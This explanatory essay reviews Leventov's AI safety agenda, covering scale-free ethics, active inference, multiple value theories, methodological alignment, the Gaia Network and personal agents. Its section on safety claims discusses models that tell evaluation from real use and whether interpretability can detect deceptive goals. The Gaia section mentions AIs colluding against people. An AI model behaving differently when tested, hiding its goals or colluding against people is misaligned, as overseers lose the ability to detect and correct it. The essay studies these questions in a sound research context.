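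Researchers have not settled even the descriptive half of this question. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, simulated groups of 4 to 100 active inference agents that voted on which of three gambling levers to pull. They fitted a model to each group's choices as if the group were a single agent. When all the members had the same preferences and were equally decisive, and each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, the group was as decisive as its members. It was much more decisive when the option with the most votes always won. When the members wanted different things, the group's choices looked noisy. A modeller therefore cannot work out a city's preferences from its citizens' without knowing how they make decisions together. Waade and colleagues also leave open whether a group's free energy, under the group's own model, equals the sum of its members'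 free energies.

The two levels can match exactly in special cases. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) found an exact match in a mathematical model of interacting magnets, but simple changes to the agents or their interactions destroyed it. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish as a single agent that senses where its surroundings are darker. According to that paper, studying whole groups as agents was still the less common approach.

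The moral half of the question needs concepts that this mathematics does not yet contain. Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical agency*, argues that AI safety lacks a good formalism for agents made of other agents, and hopes for one that can express a larger agent being kind to its parts. Kulveit's example is how people treat their own conflicting desires. Some suppress them, while others look for arrangements that suit all of them. With a formal concept of kindness, researchers could at least state what is wrong with a city that works its nurses to death.

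### Time, context, consciousness and effort

Leventov also asks how an agent should compare a large reduction in surprise over one year with a small one over ten. The answer depends on how much the agent discounts later years, which the free energy principle does not specify. Suppose one plan lowers surprise by 5 nats in the first year and has no later effect, while another lowers it by 1 nat in each of ten years. If all years count equally, the second plan is better, with a total reduction of 10 nats. If each year counts 20% less than the one before, the second plan is worth only about 4.5 nats, and the first is better.

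The question about context comes from quantum theory. A physicist can measure a particle's position or its momentum precisely, but not both at once, and so has to choose which uncertainty to remove. Leventov thinks agents in general face such choices and asks how they should make them. These choices differ from ordinary conflicts of duty, such as that of a judge whose brother is on trial and who cannot be both an impartial judge and a loyal sister. Moral philosophers discussed conflicts like hers long before quantum theory.

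Consciousness creates a more serious difficulty. By Leventov's standard, a species is more competent than any animal in it because it survives much longer, so an ethics that ranked agents by their success at avoiding surprise would put the species above all its members. But a species is far less conscious than an animal, if it is conscious at all, and most people think a universe without consciousness would have little or no value. Leventov wants scale-free ethics either to account for this intuition or to explain why it is wrong, and he suggests that ethics and the theory of consciousness may turn out to be the same theory.

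A usable ethics has to include a rule for when to stop deliberating, because deliberation takes time and effort. An ambulance dispatcher who traced every consequence of each decision, for example, would send help too late. This stopping rule is the part of the agenda with the most existing science behind it, from research on bounded rationality. But researchers in that field judge a decision by how well it serves a given aim, and scale-free ethics is supposed to supply the aim.

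### Whether brains "got ethics right"

Leventov doubts that human communities can serve as a test of scale-free ethics, since people built them on imperfect intuitions. He looks instead to the brain, where populations of neurons might have "got ethics right" over millions of years, much longer than people have had to improve their societies. Brains are also the only things we know to be conscious.

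The analogy between neurons and citizens has three weaknesses. First, neurons in one body share almost all their genes and can reproduce those genes only through the body, so evolution has done little to favour competition among them. Citizens have separate lives and often incompatible interests, which is why they need ethics. Second, the brain's methods would be appalling in a society. In many parts of the developing nervous system, roughly half of the neurons die, which helps match the number of cells to the connections they have to make. Finally, Leventov discounts human communities because their customs depend on the accidents of evolutionary history, but the organisation of the brain depends on those accidents too.

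The analogy relies on inferring that something is good because it lasts. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but that does not justify it. Natural selection favours arrangements that leave descendants, whether or not they are fair or kind to their members. Neuroscience may still show how billions of parts can coordinate without a central ruler. A designer of institutions could use that knowledge, but would have to decide the institution's purpose on other grounds.

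### Several theories of value at once

On 24 April 2023, Leventov published a follow-up to the February post, arguing that researchers should use several theories of human value together. He had promised that the follow-up would compare his approach with three other views of how to do safety research: the search for mathematically reliable agent designs, Pragmatic AI Safety and Reform AI Alignment. It doesn't include that comparison, so readers never learn why he prefers his approach to these.

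Leventov reasons that people are complex systems, so a mathematical model far simpler than a person must leave out some of what people value. A model detailed enough to capture everything, such as a simulation of a whole brain, might itself be able to suffer. He concludes that no theory will "solve" alignment, and would treat it as an engineering process in which developers keep adding checks until everyone with a stake in the system agrees that it is good enough to release.

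The premise is weaker than it looks, because a simple model can be accurate about what matters for a given purpose. Temperature and pressure summarise some 10²³ gas molecules well enough for an engineer to design a boiler. Even if human values do not average out as molecules do, as Leventov could answer, a developer may not need a complete model of them. An AI that reliably asks before doing anything irreversible can be safe even if it is ignorant of much that people care about.

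Leventov uses figures he calls fictitious to illustrate the benefit of several theories. Theory A might capture 90% of the complexity of human values, A and B together 95%, and A, B and C together 97%. Each added theory contributes less, but he expects it to help more than spending the same effort on improving A alone. This is partly why he sets a limit of five to seven established theories. He would have AI companies develop different ones and share the results.

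How much the extra theories help depends on whether they have the same gaps. If each of the three misses 10% of human values and the gaps are independent, the values that all three miss will make up only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the total. If the gaps coincide, all three will miss the same 10%, and the second and third theories will add nothing. Leventov's 3% lies between the two, but it is thirty times the figure for independent gaps.

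Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same reasoning to AI safety methods. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if the failures always coincided. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are cheapest to use today, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model applied what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. The analysis is exploratory and concerns techniques, not theories of value, but it shows that using many methods can provide less protection than their number suggests.

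Leventov thinks it very unlikely that all the existing theories share a blind spot, but his own account of ethics suggests otherwise. If most moral theories reconstruct the same human intuitions, and nearly all of them are unprepared for AIs and organoids, they do share one. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Applied to theories of value, their advice would allow an unfamiliar theory, while Leventov's preference for established theories that AI companies or influential researchers already use would tend to exclude it.

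### Who decides when theories conflict

Coverage figures also don't show whether theories conflict in practice. Two theories can require opposite actions, and adding a third may produce a third answer. For example, if a hospital has one dose of a scarce drug, its AI might have to choose between giving it to the patient most likely to recover and holding a lottery that gives every patient an equal chance.

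Suppose an AI checks its plans against seven theories, each of which wrongly rejects one acceptable plan in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. If a plan must pass all seven, the AI will reject about 52% of acceptable plans. If a plan needs to pass only a majority, it will reject about 0.3%. But majority rule will always override a value that only one theory recognises, and the reason for using several theories was to catch such values. Leventov leaves the final judgement to the system's stakeholders, but does not explain who counts as a stakeholder or what should happen if they disagree.

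A reader of the follow-up asked whether two friendly AIs with different theories of human value might see each other as enemies and go to war. Leventov replied that AIs with a proper understanding of science would regard their theories as tools, not as the truth about value. He expected their predictions to differ only in obscure thought experiments or about the very distant future, where he thought models of human value were the wrong tool. If each AI captured 98% of human values by a different method, they might agree on 97%, and he saw no problem in that.

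The reply understates how much a small disagreement can matter. People who agree about nearly everything still fight over abortion, borders and the treatment of animals, and the remaining 3% could include which AI should be in charge. The reply also assumes that both AIs reason about evidence and theories in the same way. Leventov had argued earlier that month that such agreement is important.

### Agreement on method before agreement on goals

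*Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (April 2023) began as Leventov's comment on a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Leventov had started to suspect that goals are not very important. An active inference agent compares plans, each a sequence of actions and predicted states of the world, and can revise any of those states at the next step. Alignment should therefore concern the agent's whole model of the world, from which it derives its plans.

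He divides this model into three overlapping parts. Methodology covers how the agent reasons, including its standards of evidence, logic and way of deliberating about ethics. Science covers how the agent thinks the world works, from physics to psychology. Facts are its beliefs about the current state of the world, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Methodological alignment comes first because agents who reason alike can settle their scientific disagreements, and then their factual ones. Two doctors who disagree about a patient's blood pressure can measure it again, but more measurements may not help if one trusts clinical trials and the other trusts only tradition.

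Leventov gives the example of asking an AI to "make people happy". To do this, the AI needs a scientific theory of what happiness is and a way to tell whether people are happy. It also needs an ethical view on how many people must be happy, whether other creatures may suffer in the process, whether the happiness of AIs matters, and whether it would be better to merge people with machines. Without agreement on all this, he writes, the request is a gamble with almost no chance of success.

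The example is a good argument against short instructions. The stronger claim, that agents whose models agree will also come to agree on goals, does not follow from active inference. In the earlier heating example, the agent preferred "warm" with probability 0.9 and chose plan A (80% warm) over plan B (50% warm). An agent with the same beliefs that preferred "warm" with probability only 0.1 would calculate a risk of 1.36 nats for plan A and 0.51 for plan B, and would choose B. To rule out such cases, Leventov has to assume that a shared way of deliberating about ethics would lead both agents to the same preferences. That requires the theory of ethics that he says nobody has yet.

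A commenter found another gap. Two identical copies of an agent will have to compete if they are put in a place with enough resources for only one. Each may have the goal "I survive", but "I" refers to a different agent in each case. Leventov called this a valid caveat and conceded that he should have given more weight to game theory. The gap matters because scarcity is common. People and AIs could agree on method, science and every relevant fact and still compete for the same electricity, so they would need a rule for dividing it and a reason to obey the rule.

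### Living together without a shared ethics

Rules of this kind are central to a rival view, in which a shared ethics is neither available nor necessary. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to the parallel postulate in geometry, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, they describe society as a patchwork quilt. Communities keep their different values, and conventions, courts and legislatures stitch the communities together.

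Four principles for AI follow: a system should know the context in which it operates, communities should be able to adapt it to their own norms, it should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and several overlapping authorities should govern it. For example, a risky joke may be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one for technical support, even if both run on the same model.

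This directly challenges methodological alignment. Leibo and colleagues argue that standards of evidence are also norms that differ between communities, so Leventov cannot assume a common method that will lead to agreement on science and facts. They point to the many disagreements that have persisted despite education, information and time to think. This evidence shows that agreement is slow and may never come, but not what people would believe under ideal conditions, because nobody has ever lived under them.

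Critics on LessWrong objected that most alignment researchers want AI to share human goals and are not looking for an objective morality. This defense applies less to Leventov than to most researchers, since he hopes to derive an ethics from general principles. He does share part of the patchwork view, in that he rejects coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown closer together. Leibo and colleagues treat that proposal as a prime example of the search for convergence.

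Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They argue that a quilt can have any pattern but needs sound stitching, and that researchers can study which institutions keep conflict from getting out of control. They accept that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held rules of procedure and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. Together, these are a small shared ethics, whatever its origin. The patchwork also depends on no member becoming strong enough to ignore the rest. For an AI that might become that strong, they propose feedback from many independent sources that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they do not show how to build it.

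### One ethics and many theories

Leventov's two hopes for ethics conflict. If every tractable theory of value leaves something out, so will scale-free ethics, and it cannot be the principled theory that replaces the rules of thumb. If scale-free ethics does replace them, the other theories are needed only until it is finished.

The two hopes fit together best if scale-free ethics is a theory of how agents should settle their differences, while the many theories describe what the agents value. Leventov's February post allows this reading, because it places scale-free ethics in the curriculum for methodological alignment, alongside logic and standards of evidence. Such an ethics might require the city to ask for the nurse's consent, limit her hours and let her appeal, and leave her and the other citizens to argue about the value of rest and public health. It would not involve calculating whether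 her surprise outweighs the city's. It would also give the cloned agents a fair way to divide what they both need.

A drawback of this reading is that its rules about consent and appeal are moral commitments, which don't follow from physics or the free energy principle. Leibo and colleagues warn that even minimal principles carry the assumptions of the culture they were written in. The rules also would not apply at every scale, since a neuron can't refuse or appeal against anything, as a nurse can with a night shift.

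## Applying the theories to AI models and to society

Two months before the February post, Leventov used active inference to describe the AI models of the day in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*. It came out in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT, and deals mostly with large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text.

### A model's copies as one agent

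A popular AI model runs as thousands of copies on different chips. Leventov treats them all as one "batch agent", because the free energy principle only requires a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and the copies don't have to be in one place. This condition is so easy to meet that a thousand identical thermostats in different houses would also meet it, and calling them one agent would teach us little.

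After training, copies of a model answer millions of prompts, but none of the answers changes the model. Leventov concludes that the model cannot experience time or plan across conversations. It can do so only within a chat, where the earlier messages are part of its input. This description doesn't fit agents that keep notes between sessions. He attributes longer-term planning to the lineage, meaning the successive versions of a model together with the developers who decide what comes next.

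Self-evidencing, the essay's central concept, means acting to confirm what kind of thing one is. A model trained on other people's conversations could continue a dialogue in almost any voice, and it self-evidences to the extent that it continues in its own. ChatGPT does this when it answers as OpenAI's assistant, and fails to when a user talks it into playing an unfiltered character. Leventov equates having a goal with self-evidencing, since he holds that to have a goal is to believe "I'm an agent that pursues goal X".

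Leventov proposed removing from the training data every dialogue in which someone asks what an unclear question means, then testing whether the model still asks for clarification. If it did, it would be seeking information before acting, as active inference predicts. Chatbots now often ask for clarification, but their developers also train them on human ratings of their answers. Leventov accepted that the habit would be weaker evidence if it appeared only after that training.

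Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argued in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that the main difference between language models and ordinary active inference agents is that the models lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. Someone reaching for a cup can see that they missed and correct the movement. A model in training predicts existing text, and its predictions don't change that text. Kulveit and colleagues thought the loop might soon close, which could make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

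Coding agents have since closed part of the loop. They run a program, read the error message and try again, though usually without any change to the underlying model. It is harder to tell whether the predicted drive has appeared. An agent that rewrites a program until it passes a test is changing the world to match a target, but reinforcement learning explains that behaviour equally well.

### Three claims about safety

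The essay also makes three claims that matter for AI safety. Later work is relevant to the claims about training and interpretability, although it was not designed to test them.

Leventov was very sceptical that chat models would learn to tell training from deployment, because their training text would include conversations between users and earlier versions of the same model, which look just like real use. He allowed for exceptions, such as a time stamp or special marker that revealed the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one item of each kind, the best model would rate the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

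These results concern tests rather than training, so they don't directly refute Leventov. But they weaken his reasoning, which relied on the two kinds of text being too similar to tell apart, because models can evidently pick up small differences in style and setting. Much of today's training also consists of computer-graded tasks, which look less like ordinary conversations than the text he had in mind.

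Leventov thought very good interpretability tools would be necessary and "pretty much sufficient" to detect a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its good behaviour fails to keep up. He expected a model to have an internal feature that represents the model itself, connected to features that represent its goals. He argued that researchers could find these connections because the connections would have to grow strong before the model was clever enough to hide them. A goal could also go unnoticed without the model hiding it, if the network stored it in a form the tools weren't designed to detect, but Leventov considered this extremely unlikely.

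Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took the opposite view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda saw interpretability as one useful layer of defence among several, since researchers cannot be sure their tools have found everything that matters. Leventov's claim remains untested because nobody has tools as good as he imagined.

The third claim concerns social pressure. Groups tend to make rebels conform or expel them, and Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues (2022) had suggested using this tendency to keep AIs predictable. Leventov adopted the idea only as an auxiliary tool. But he expected AIs to deal with one another more than with people, because similar systems can predict each other more easily. Much of the pressure on an AI would then come from other AIs.

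An AI that copies its neighbours is predictable to anyone who knows them, but it is no more honest than they are. If most of them cheat, the pressure to fit in pushes the AI to cheat too. AIs can also put pressure on people. Leventov repeats an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which Facebook's algorithms polarised users because that made their clicks easier to predict.

### From theories of cognition to circuits

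The claim about interpretability assumes that researchers can recognise a "self" or a "goal" inside a network. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* proposes a chain of theories to help them do so. The chain starts with a general theory of cognition, such as active inference. It then moves down through theories of machine learning and deep learning, and theories of the circuits inside networks, to the behaviour of a particular model on particular chips. Each theory is a more specific version of the one above and supplies evidence for it.

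Leventov also expects evidence for a general theory to support the more specific theories linked to it. For example, evidence from neuroscience that favours active inference should raise confidence in a theory of circuits that fits active inference. This works only if the general theory implies something about circuits; it isn't enough that the two theories don't contradict each other. In 2023, Leventov knew of no work connecting Anthropic's theories of interpretability to any general theory of cognition.

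Leventov himself proposed one link, drawing on work by the physicist Chris Fields and colleagues: the features inside a network are reference frames. A reference frame is a physical standard for measuring something, such as a metre stick. In simple cases, a feature is a direction in the list of numbers a layer computes. Suppose the "dog" direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's activity is (3, 4), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong signal, whereas activity of (4, −3) gives a reading of 0.

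Reference frames can be used both to measure things and to make them, as when a carpenter uses one metre stick to measure a plank and to cut another to the same length. If Leventov's link holds, a direction that detects dogs should also make the model write about dogs when researchers strengthen it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it until the model described itself as the bridge. This result fits Leventov's link, but it fits ordinary theories of circuits just as well. It would count against the link if many features detected a concept reliably but had no effect on the output at any strength.

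The physics adds something new only where reference frames do not commute, which means that the order of two measurements changes the results. Leventov tentatively suggested that this happens in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes errors. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an activity of (1, 0) gives a correct reading of 1 for the first and a false reading of 0.6 for the second. But taking a reading does not change the activity, so both readings are the same in either order, and the suggestion fails in this simple case.

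He also wanted to connect theories of contextual cognition with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. But a neuron whose meaning changes with the text doesn't establish that connection. Contextuality requires measurements that no single joint distribution can fit. Researchers can record all of a network's neurons at once for any given text, which gives those measurements a joint distribution.

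### Tools and agents

If researchers could find goals inside a network, they might try to build a powerful AI without any. Leventov doubts that a tool with no agency at all is physically possible. He asks whether a system with almost no agency would balance usefulness and safety better than an agent with its own ethics, and which would fit better into a society of people and AIs. Theft complicates the comparison, because the filters a company puts around a tool offer no protection if someone steals the model without them. A stolen agent would still have its ethics, though the thief could train them away unless researchers found a way to prevent that.

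*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a detailed case for building AI as tools rather than agents. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would weigh competing theories of the world and could act as a guardrail for other AIs. Leventov warned that research on tools and agents might advance AI capabilities more than safety. He urged anyone interested to talk to other safety researchers first and perhaps to work in private, though privacy is hard to reconcile with an agenda that needs experts from many fields.

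### Designing a civilisation

Leventov's largest question is how people, AIs and institutions should fit together. He calls the combined system civilisational intelligence and sketches several forms it could take. One superintelligent AI could govern everything. Many autonomous AIs could live alongside people under collective government. Separate components, none very capable alone, could produce a superintelligence when they interact. The system could also be a hybrid of these forms.

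He would compare these designs on qualities that include:

- how reliably they stay aligned with people
- resistance to parasites and takeover
- freedom to change their values later
- resilience to shocks, such as a nearby supernova
- stability while the AIs improve themselves.

The qualities can conflict. A central AI could respond to a disaster quickly, but if its values were wrong, nothing would be left to correct them. Leventov does not rank the qualities or score the designs, although he argued in the 2022 essay that the highest level should be collective, because people could not predict the behavior of a central AI that worked out the right norms for the planet.

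Leventov thinks researchers should design this system deliberately, since otherwise markets and politics will produce one that nobody chose. A good reason to agree is that evolution works by discarding failures, and humanity has only one civilisation. But no designer has the necessary knowledge or authority. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner can't collect the knowledge of local circumstances spread among millions of people. Even a perfect plan would need the consent of governments and companies that might lose power under it.

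### The Gaia Network

By the end of 2023, Leventov had moved towards Hayek's side. With Rafael Kaufmann, he published *Gaia Network* in December 2023 and *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* in January 2024. Both build on the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). In that plan, people would use advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world, then verify mathematically that, within the simulation, an AI's plans respect human preferences and avoid catastrophe. Kaufmann and Leventov shared the aim but doubted that a massive top-down effort could achieve it.

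They proposed something more like the web, with models of cause and effect in place of pages. Each model would describe one thing, such as a farm, and its owner would connect it to local data. The models would exchange findings on general questions but keep the raw data private. Suppose one study finds that a new maize strain raises yields by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds 10%, with a standard error of 5. The usual statistical weighting gives a pooled estimate of 12%, and a farmer's model could start from that figure instead of a guess.

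Each model would also calculate how much a contribution had reduced its free energy, and the reduction would serve as a currency for rewarding useful research. But each model would calculate this separately, so a reduction in one field wouldn't be worth the same as in another. Kaufmann and Leventov recognised that the network would need exchange rates, but had not finished working out how to set prices.

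For AI safety, the network would act as a gatekeeper. Before an AI took a high-stakes action, software would consult the relevant models and estimate the chance of harm, accounting for uncertainty in the models. The primer calls this a "fringe benefit" because farmers and companies would already maintain the models for their own purposes. That is attractive, but commercial models will be best where data is plentiful, and a dangerous AI may do something for which there is no data.

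The network would also have to withstand lies. If a third study falsely reported a 40% gain with a standard error of 1, the pooled estimate would jump from 12% to about 39%. Kaufmann and Leventov say that each model could choose whom to trust, and that a permanent record would let it later discount bad contributions. When a reader of the primer asked about bad actors, the reply was that the mechanisms for trust and for detecting collusion did not exist yet and were a "research bet". The December post also raises the risk that competition to build better agents could draw general AIs into the network, where they might collude against people.

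One commenter found that post "very confusing" and asked for concrete examples. Leventov offered several, including an agent that decides when to store electricity, but the commenter pointed out that people could already build such things without Gaia. Leventov agreed that joining a nearly empty network would bring little benefit, and favoured letting start-ups build separate products first and agree on a shared protocol once they had something worth exchanging. Kaufmann gave a better example from his company, Digital Gaia: farmers who restore land struggle to prove the results to donors and buyers of carbon credits.

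Digital Gaia had built a prototype for this purpose, called Fangorn, in the first half of 2023. It combined satellite data with reports from farming projects in Colombia to predict the health of each plot and, where possible, recommend actions. Kaufmann said the pilot's users kept asking for a finished version, but the company lacked the money to make one. The pilot left out the free energy currency and the trust models, the parts a global network would most depend on. Digital Gaia's *gaia hub*, a public code library from 2023, included a working example for an indoor hemp farm in Virginia, but its outdoor and agroforestry versions were still to come.

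Work on the gatekeeper idea has progressed a little further. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025), which cites both Gaia posts, tested it in a simplified driving simulation. Gatekeepers estimated the risk to nearby traffic and changed a car's driving when the risk was too high. Safety improved even when only a small share of the cars had gatekeepers. This shows that a free energy measure can guide a local safety rule, but road traffic is far easier to model than an economy.

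### Personal agents

In his June 2025 post *Personal agents*, Leventov argued that new institutions for the AI age would remain prototypes unless individuals had their own AI agents to take part in them. He expected large companies to offer agents that book holidays, but to avoid offering ones that represent their users in a political assembly or help them organise.

Leventov proposed open-source agents that people would run on rented servers they controlled. The agents would share one store of memories, and a manager agent would guide non-programmers through the setup. He knew that privacy alone would not attract many users, since people had shown little interest in hosting their own email and calendars for about 20 years. He relied instead on convenience and lower cost, estimating that most people would pay well under $10 a month, compared with the usual $20 subscription. He worried most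 that people would download agents containing malware, so he wanted a public directory of code that AI tools had checked.

The post received one comment on LessWrong and only an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. An obvious objection is that companies and governments will also have agents, and can afford better ones, so personal agents might save people money without changing the balance of power.

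Software of this kind has since appeared, apparently without Leventov's involvement. *Clawdbot* (2026) describes an open-source agent, later renamed OpenClaw, that runs on the user's machine and works through their existing chat apps. The writer Gwern Branwen has founded a start-up to build a more personal kind, which learns from its user's corrections. In *guardian angel*, Branwen accepts that an open-source community could do the work but thinks a company makes more sense, because the agents will need strong protection against AI-equipped attackers. The start-up plans to serve chief executives and researchers first, whereas Leventov wanted ordinary people to be able to afford the agents from the beginning.
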